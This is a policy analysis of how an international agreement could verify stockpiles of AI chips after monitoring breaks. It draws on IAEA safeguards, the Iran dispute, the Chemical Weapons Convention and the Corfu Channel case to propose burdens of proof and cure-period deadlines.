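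A year later North Korea unloaded its reactor and destroyed much of the remaining evidence. Inspectors wanted to select fuel rods from known positions in the core, which would have helped them work out whether the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea instead offered them rods from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core each had come from. The rods still existed, but inspectors could no longer use them to test North Korea's account. The GAO, which audits the US government, later reported that North Korea also would not let the IAEA monitor its liquid waste tanks, and that altering the waste could damage critical evidence.

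### Which conditions carry over to chips

Nuclear archaeology is the field of reconstructing what reactors and enrichment plants did in the past. For example, the mix of isotopes in a reactor's graphite changes as the reactor runs. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* says that inspectors can use these isotopes to estimate total plutonium production without the operator's records.

But *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) also notes that the method yields nothing if a state breaks off cooperation, as North Korea did, before anyone takes the measurements. For enrichment plants, *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) describes a way to detect radiation damage in plastic gaskets after a plant has made enough material for a single weapon.

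Even with such methods, large uncertainties remain. The same work cites an estimate that the world's past production of weapons-usable material is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, enough for about 5,000 nuclear weapons. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) argues that if a state has concealed its past operations, inspectors will probably need a detailed reconstruction before they can trust its declaration.

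Chips have no part that records past use as reactor graphite does, and computation leaves no waste to weigh, so inspectors cannot draw up a balance like the one for South Africa's uranium. The nearest substitute is a record of electricity use, because a large training run needs a lot of power and someone outside the storage site may have metered it.

Cooperation and long records like South Africa's would be just as useful for chips. An agreement should require the holding state to keep power, network and staff-access records for as long as the chips exist, including records from any data hall that could have run them. Digital logs may be easier to forge than fifteen years of plant records, so each site should send the monitoring body signed copies of its logs as it creates them.

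North Korea's reactor case also suggests that, after a break in continuity, staff should leave every crate and server where it is until inspectors have recorded its position. If one rack contains servers with unexplained hours of operation, inspectors may be able to tell from its position which door or camera to investigate, but not once staff have rearranged the equipment.

### Living with the remaining doubt

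Some doubt will remain even if the state cooperates fully. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that a new baseline in Iran would still carry a significant risk of being incomplete, and asked whether the United States could accept that uncertainty. Governments would face the same question about chips, and they have four main technical options.

| Option | What it helps with | What it leaves unresolved | Main cost |
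|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the upper limit against the state's allowance | Computation the state may have gained | Any model it trained | An honest state loses computation it never used |
| Quarantine the chips | Alterations that tests may yet find | Any model it trained | The chips stay idle |
| Monitor more closely | A second break, and large-scale use of a hidden model | Small-scale use of the model | More inspectors and equipment |
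| Destroy the chips | All further use of these chips | Any model it trained | About $300 million for the example store |

**Charging the upper limit** requires an agreement that gives each state a total allowance of computation. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose limits individual training runs instead. If a state had an allowance of 10^26 FLOP a year, the 45-day break would use up 16 per cent of it. This remedy is reasonable if the agreement is meant to slow a state's overall progress, but it makes little sense under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, because giving up permitted work would not undo a forbidden run.

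A fixed charge also gives a state less reason to leave the chips idle, because it expects to be charged for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not it uses them. The monitoring body should therefore reduce the charge when the evidence supports a smaller figure, which would also encourage states to maintain backup meters and cameras.

Quarantine gives inspectors time to finish their tests, and it has little downside for chips that were going to stay in storage anyway. If a monitored facility is waiting to use the chips, each month of delay is a real loss, so the monitoring body should set a date for reviewing the quarantine.

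Closer monitoring can include people as well as chips. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, although their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. These methods are especially useful after a break in monitoring because people can describe what happened while the cameras were off. Moving 10,000 chips and running them for weeks would take drivers, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. A secret run on one server might involve only two or three people, so these methods are less likely to expose it.

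**Destroying the chips** prevents the state from using them to continue a saved training run. It does not eliminate existing copies of a model, and it destroys evidence, so inspectors should finish examining the chips first. Destruction is easiest to justify when the upper limit is high and the monitoring body could not respond in time to another break in continuity.

For the 45-day break, the monitoring body should quarantine the chips immediately and put most of its effort into lowering the upper limit on the computation they could have done. If the limit falls below 10^22 FLOP, these chips alone could not have completed a training run that needed approval, and they can return to ordinary storage. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, extra visits and interviews are a proportionate response. If the limit stays above 10^24 FLOP, governments should plan for the possibility that a forbidden model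 exists and destroy the chips unless they can guard them much better than before.

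## Who must prove what, and how long a state has to repair a break

A state whose chips are quarantined or destroyed after a break will ask which obligation it violated, so an agreement should say in advance who has to prove what, and by when. Nuclear law is fairly clear about proof but sets hardly any deadlines. No treaty on AI chips is in force, so no state yet has to account to anyone for its chips.

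### What a state owes nuclear inspectors

Most states without nuclear weapons accept inspections under agreements that follow one model, INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), uses the same article numbering as the model. Articles 68, 73 and 19 matter most after a break.

Article 68 requires a state to make a special report "without delay" if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if containment has changed unexpectedly so that someone could remove material without permission. Under the second condition, a hole in a storeroom wall is enough, even if nothing is missing. Article 97 extends the duty to international shipments, where a significant delay can be a reason to report.

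Article 73 allows special inspections to check such a report or when the state's information is inadequate. This power is limited because the agency needs the state's agreement to enter places outside its routine access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, the two arbitrators have another 30 days to choose a third, and the tribunal has no deadline for its ruling. In urgent cases, the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration has begun.

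Under Article 19, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take this finding to arbitration.

The Board can make this finding without proof of diversion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces the wording to the negotiators of the model agreement, who thought the agency was unlikely ever to prove diversion because real cases would seldom be clear-cut. So they let the Board act on suspicions that the state had failed to dispel. Carlson adds that a state's refusal to cooperate can be enough for a finding of non-compliance, even if the agency reaches no conclusion about diversion.

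States have some protection too. The negotiators did not want the Board to act on trivial problems. In Carlson's view, the Board can find that a state has diverted material only if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not. He counts six countries that the Board found in non-compliance between 1991 and 2011. The Board did not make that finding for South Korea or Egypt, which had failed to declare some nuclear material or activities, partly because of poor training and weak oversight.

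### The legal dispute over Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. In the same resolution, the Board separately found under Article 19 that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel began bombing the next day, so neither finding was about the uranium that inspectors lost track of during the war.

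The bombing led to a new dispute over reporting. In the summer of 2025 the IAEA proposed that Iran send a special report on its enriched uranium. In November it reminded Iran that Article 68 required it to report without delay on the damaged facilities and their material. By June 2026, according to the IAEA, Iran had not provided one.

Iran argues that the IAEA safeguards agreement does not fit its situation. Iran Daily's *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails to address post-war conditions* quotes Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, as saying that the agreement was meant for "normal conditions, not wartime situations". In its February 2026 letter to the agency, Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and said that carrying them out would be inconsistent with its essential security.

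The United States and Israel attacked again later that month. In an unofficial paper that June, Iran (2026) said the new attacks had confirmed its threat assessment, which some Western governments had called a pretext. In August, Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

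The IAEA maintains that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. According to the agency, Grossi replied to the February letter that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on an end to perceived threats. The agency had already offered to discuss special arrangements for the damaged sites that would take Iran's security concerns into account.

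The text of the agreement mostly supports the agency. Under Article 76(d), if Iran concludes that "any unusual circumstances" require extended limits on access, the two sides must promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. War surely qualifies, so Iran may seek something like the protocol Eslami wants, but the clause does not allow it to stop cooperating until it has one. The agreement that Grossi and Araghchi signed in Cairo in September 2025 served much the same purpose as such a protocol, and Iran ended it ten weeks later.

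General international law also gives Iran a limited excuse. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. It does not excuse a state because an obligation has become harder to meet, and it lasts only as long as the impossibility. Nobody could inspect a collapsed tunnel during the bombing, but Iran could have written a report after the fighting stopped. Between the June 2025 attacks and late February 2026, it also admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material.

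Iran's better argument is that a truthful report could have revealed the uranium's location to an attacker. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report to it and the Security Council on the uranium, including its locations. The United States sits on both bodies and had already bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities. The safeguards agreement protects confidential information but allows the agency to give the Board specific details where necessary. The risk of attack does not cancel Iran's duty to report, but a chip agreement should avoid it. Governments need to know only whether inspectors have verified the chips, so exact locations should stay within the monitoring body.

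The two sides also disagree about what a lack of evidence means. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* responded to a May 2025 agency report by arguing that the absence of evidence of diversion reaffirmed the peaceful nature of Iran's programme. That argument has some weight when inspectors have good access and find nothing, but very little after a break, when nobody can find such evidence.

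Consequences came slowly. On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board repeated its Article 19 finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, and again demanded action "without delay" but set no date. By mid-September, fifteen months after the original finding, it had referred Iran to the Security Council. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026) called this the first such referral in decades. PressTV's *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), a commentary from Iranian state media, said Western powers were using the agency to pressure Iran.

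### Deadlines in other agreements

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a 24-day limit for resolving the agency's requests to visit undeclared locations. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle the agency's concerns. If they failed, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, with five of its eight members enough to carry a vote. Iran then had three days to comply.

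Complaints that a party had broken the deal went through a longer process. The commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint, foreign ministers could take another 15, and the commission had a final five days if an advisory panel had given an opinion. The complaining state could then notify the Security Council. After 30 more days, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Without extensions, this took about 65 days. Britain, France and Germany notified the Council in August 2025, and according to the Board the old resolutions applied again from 28 September, though Iran considers the move void.

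The Chemical Weapons Convention works much faster. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, and the convention's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and within 108 hours it must let the team in. It may protect secrets by restricting what inspectors see, but must then make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these deadlines are untested in a real dispute.

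For the example store, 24 days would be far too long. If a thief needed 14 days to install all 10,000 chips, the chips could run for the remaining ten days and perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit of 10^24. On the chemical inspectors' timetable of about five days, including the minimum notice, a team would reach the store while the thief was still installing the chips.

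Both agreements also make action the default. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, and the old sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, needs a majority before it can act. For chips, where a few days matter, the first steps after a missed deadline should be automatic.

### What inspectors may infer from missing evidence

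After a break, the holding state controls most of the remaining evidence, including the building, the staff and the electricity bills. If it does not produce that evidence, a court or inspector may draw a conclusion against it, called an adverse inference. The best-known international precedent for reasoning in such cases is the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents a victim from getting direct proof, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that coastal lookouts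 would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

The court required its inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt, although the judgment is sometimes taken to mean that a state with exclusive control must prove its innocence. When Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, the court inferred no more from the refusal than the events themselves supported.

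A monitoring body should be similarly careful about what it infers from a refusal. Suppose a storage site loses all its monitoring for 45 days, and the holding state refuses to hand over the grid company's records for the building. Inspectors can reasonably calculate the upper limit on the chips' computation as if the records would not lower it. They should not conclude from the refusal alone that the state trained a forbidden model, because the state might be hiding the power use of a military radar on the same line.

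Inferences against a state should become stronger as innocent explanations run out. The need to hide a secret radar could explain why a state refuses to hand over grid records, but not why it also clears away the debris from a fire before inspectors arrive and sends the night guards abroad. An agreement can make these inferences fairer by listing the records that each storage site must keep, so that the state knows in advance which missing records will count against it.

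### Three ways to divide the burden

An agreement could require the accuser to prove diversion, require the holding state to prove custody at all times, or move the burden of proof to the holding state once the monitoring body has shown a break. The following table applies these rules to one room of the example store, with 250 crates and 2,000 chips.

| Rule | Honest accident: lightning disables all monitoring for ten days | Staged accident: the state removes 80 servers, leaves dummies and starts a fire | Armed attack: a missile destroys the room |
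|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser proves diversion | The state is safe from a false charge, but has little reason to help with a recount | The state will probably escape, since it controls the debris | The state can keep inspectors out without any finding against it |
| The holding state proves custody | The state can produce the chips but may be unable to prove that nobody ran them | The state has to account for 640 missing chips | An enemy can put the state in violation by bombing its cameras |
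| The burden shifts after a break | The state produces the chips and its power records, and any doubt that remains is not a violation | The state has to account for the chips, and clearing the debris counts against it | The state has to report and give safe access, but does not answer for the attack itself |

The first rule suits criminal trials, where a wrong conviction is usually worse than a wrong acquittal and the police can search the suspect's house. An inspectorate has no police, so under this rule a state would benefit from destroying evidence.

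Making the state prove custody at all times would give it a strong incentive to maintain the cameras and seals. But an honest state could not always provide that proof, because chips carry no reliable trace of whether anyone used them. After the lightning strike, the 2,000 chips could have performed up to 7 × 10^23 FLOP in ten days. If the electricity meter failed too, an honest state might have no way to prove that the chips had not been used.

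Shifting the burden of proof to the state is the best of the three, and it has a nuclear precedent. Carlson writes that when a state has failed to declare material, the starting presumption is that the failure may be part of a diversion strategy, and the state has to satisfy the agency that it is not. For chips, the monitoring body would first have to use records it can authenticate to prove that the break happened. The state would then have to produce the exposed chips, explain any that are missing and hand over the records it agreed to keep.

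If the state fails to do this, the monitoring body should report that it cannot verify the chips. That finding would justify precautions such as quarantine and closer monitoring, but not penalties for cheating. Before imposing penalties, governments should have to show that deliberate diversion or tampering is more likely than not. The outage with two independent suspicious signs and a 71 per cent probability of tampering would meet that standard, but not the court's standard in Corfu Channel. For the heaviest penalties, governments should have to meet a standard closer to the court's.

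Separating precautions from blame also helps an honest state that has bad luck. If governments decide to destroy the state's chips because the upper limit is too high, they should compensate the state unless they can show that it caused the break.

A monitoring body could abuse this rule or be careless, because every failure of its own cameras might put the burden of proof on the state. If the monitoring body caused the break by maintaining its equipment poorly, it should pay for the recount. The state would still have to open the crates, because the break leaves the same uncertainty about the chips no matter who caused it.

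### Armed attack and other emergencies

An attack is the hardest case because the obvious rules for handling one can be exploited. If an attack suspended all inspections, a state could set off one small explosion and then hide its whole stock of chips. But if a state's obligations stayed the same after an attack, an enemy could bomb a storage site and then demand sanctions against its owner.

The attack should therefore excuse the state only from duties it has made impossible. If a missile destroys one room of the example store, the state can still call the monitoring body and admit inspectors to the other four. The state may keep inspectors out of the damaged room until engineers from both sides agree that the building is safe. The same rule would apply to an earthquake or a flood. The state has to prove that the emergency happened, and it is excused only while the danger lasts.

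A continuing threat is harder to handle, because an undamaged store may be the next target. Inspectors may also be at risk, and the state may want to move the chips somewhere safer. An agreement should allow an emergency move if the state tells the monitoring body before the lorries leave, or as soon as possible afterwards. An inspector could travel with the crates and keep the destination secret from member governments. If that is too dangerous, cameras and trackers could send encrypted data that only the monitoring body can read.

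States will trust such an arrangement more if they have all promised not to attack declared stores. The IAEA's General Conference has said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but Iran's were attacked anyway. A chip agreement could go further by making any member that attacks a store pay for the recount and lose its vote on what happens to the store's owner. This might not stop a determined attacker, but it would partly answer Iran's complaint that those who cause a break leave the victim to deal with the consequences.

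Missing chips are just as dangerous when the state is blameless, because somebody may still be training a model on them. The monitoring body should therefore report on the usual date that it cannot verify the chips, and give the attack as the reason.

The state can get more time by making the chips hard to run or remove. To do this, it can cut the building's power, let inspectors or their cameras watch every exit, and hand over the servers' network switches. The recount can then wait until the building is safe. The agency has tried something similar with Iran. In November 2026, it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to the Associated Press.

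### A cure period for the example store

A cure period is the time a state has to repair a lapse before it counts as a violation. For chips, the state must restore at least one layer of monitoring and account for every chip that someone could have reached. The calculation below extends the rule for the longest tolerable gap and does not come from any treaty or draft treaty.

The earlier calculation allowed 14 days for the whole response to a theft. Part of that time belongs to the state, which has to admit inspectors and help them recount. The rest is enforcement time, which other governments need to find the missing chips and shut them down. If enforcement takes nine days, the cure period is:

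*cure period = preparation time + time of harmful use − time already unobserved − enforcement time*

For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, preparation takes 14 days and harmful use takes 2.9 days. If the store has already gone unobserved for its full tolerable gap of 3 days, the cure period is 14 + 2.9 − 3 − 9, or about 5 days. The schedule starts from the last good evidence that the chips were in place.

| Stage | Deadline | What has to happen | If the state misses the deadline |
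|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An hour after anyone notices a failure, and day 3 at the latest for declaring a break | The state reports the failure, and the monitoring body checks the other layers | Late notice counts against the state |
| Access | Day 5 | Inspectors enter, watch the exits and fit new seals | All chip deliveries to the state stop |
| Recount | Day 8 | Inspectors weigh every crate and open at least 258 | The monitoring body reports that it cannot verify the chips |
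| Consequence | Day 17 | If chips are missing or nobody can verify them, governments find them and stop any computation | The chips may have performed 10^24 FLOP |

The notice deadline is realistic, because the US nuclear regulator already requires facilities under IAEA safeguards to telephone immediately if they lose more than a specified amount of material or if containment changes so that someone could remove it. Two days for access is shorter than the chemical inspectors' 108 hours, but a store is a declared site where the state has already agreed to inspections, so there should be little to negotiate. Ten teams could do the weighing and sampling in about two and a half days, then open the remaining crates over the following five days while governments prepare to act in case chips are missing.

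Stopping deliveries and reporting the failure should happen automatically unless member states vote to prevent it. A vote to begin even these modest steps might never pass if the holding state is as powerful as the United States or China. Both steps are easy to reverse if the chips turn up. Penalties should still need a vote, because they depend on a judgement about blame.

Other stores would have very different cure periods. The next table keeps enforcement at nine days and assumes three days pass before anyone declares a break. Its last column comes from the separate limit on temporary use.

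| Store | Cure period after a 3-day gap | Inspectors must be back by |
|---|---|---|
| Example store, 10^24 limit | 5 days | Day 28 |
| Example store, 10^25 limit | 31 days | Day 28 |
| 100,000 chips, 10^24 limit | 2 days | Day 28 |
| Example store with a ready data hall, 10^24 limit | None | Day 8 |
| Example store with a ready data hall, 10^25 limit | 21 days | Day 8 |

Where there is no cure period, governments have to start preparing to enforce the agreement as soon as monitoring fails. They should do the same if a break is discovered late, for example when testers find a flaw in a seal that has been on the crates for months. The state would still get the chance to account for its chips, but waiting for the result would be too risky. Even in an ordinary case, governments can save time by locating likely data halls during the recount.

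All these figures assume that the building's electricity supply is too small to run many chips on site. If it could power the whole store and setup took a day, 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four days, before the recount had begun. Power to such a store should be cut at the first sign of a break. The agreement should also limit how often a state can use the cure period, since several short breaks could add up to enough time for a forbidden training run.

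For shipments, the agreement has to say which state must repair a break within the cure period. Under the nuclear agreement, responsibility passes from the exporting state to the receiving state at a point they agree on, and no later than when the material arrives. A chip agreement could make the sending state responsible for a container until the receiving state's representative and an inspector have both signed for it. A transit state that has joined the agreement should have to report any opening of the container and give inspectors access, but should not have to account for chips it never had charge of. If its own customs officers held the container without a witness, it should also have to explain what they did.

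For a single container, the limit on temporary use sets the deadline. Inspectors should have 28 days from the last good evidence, or eight if a data hall is ready nearby. That should be enough time to deal with a storm, a port strike or uncooperative customs officials.

Five days is too short for a poorly prepared bureaucracy, and some governments will say it is too short for any. They can prepare by issuing visas to inspectors in advance, keeping spare seals at the store and giving one official the authority to open the doors. If they want a longer cure period, they can also keep fewer chips in one place. A store of 1,000 chips under the 10^24 limit would have the same 31 days as the example store under the 10^25 limit, as long as inspectors were back by day 28.
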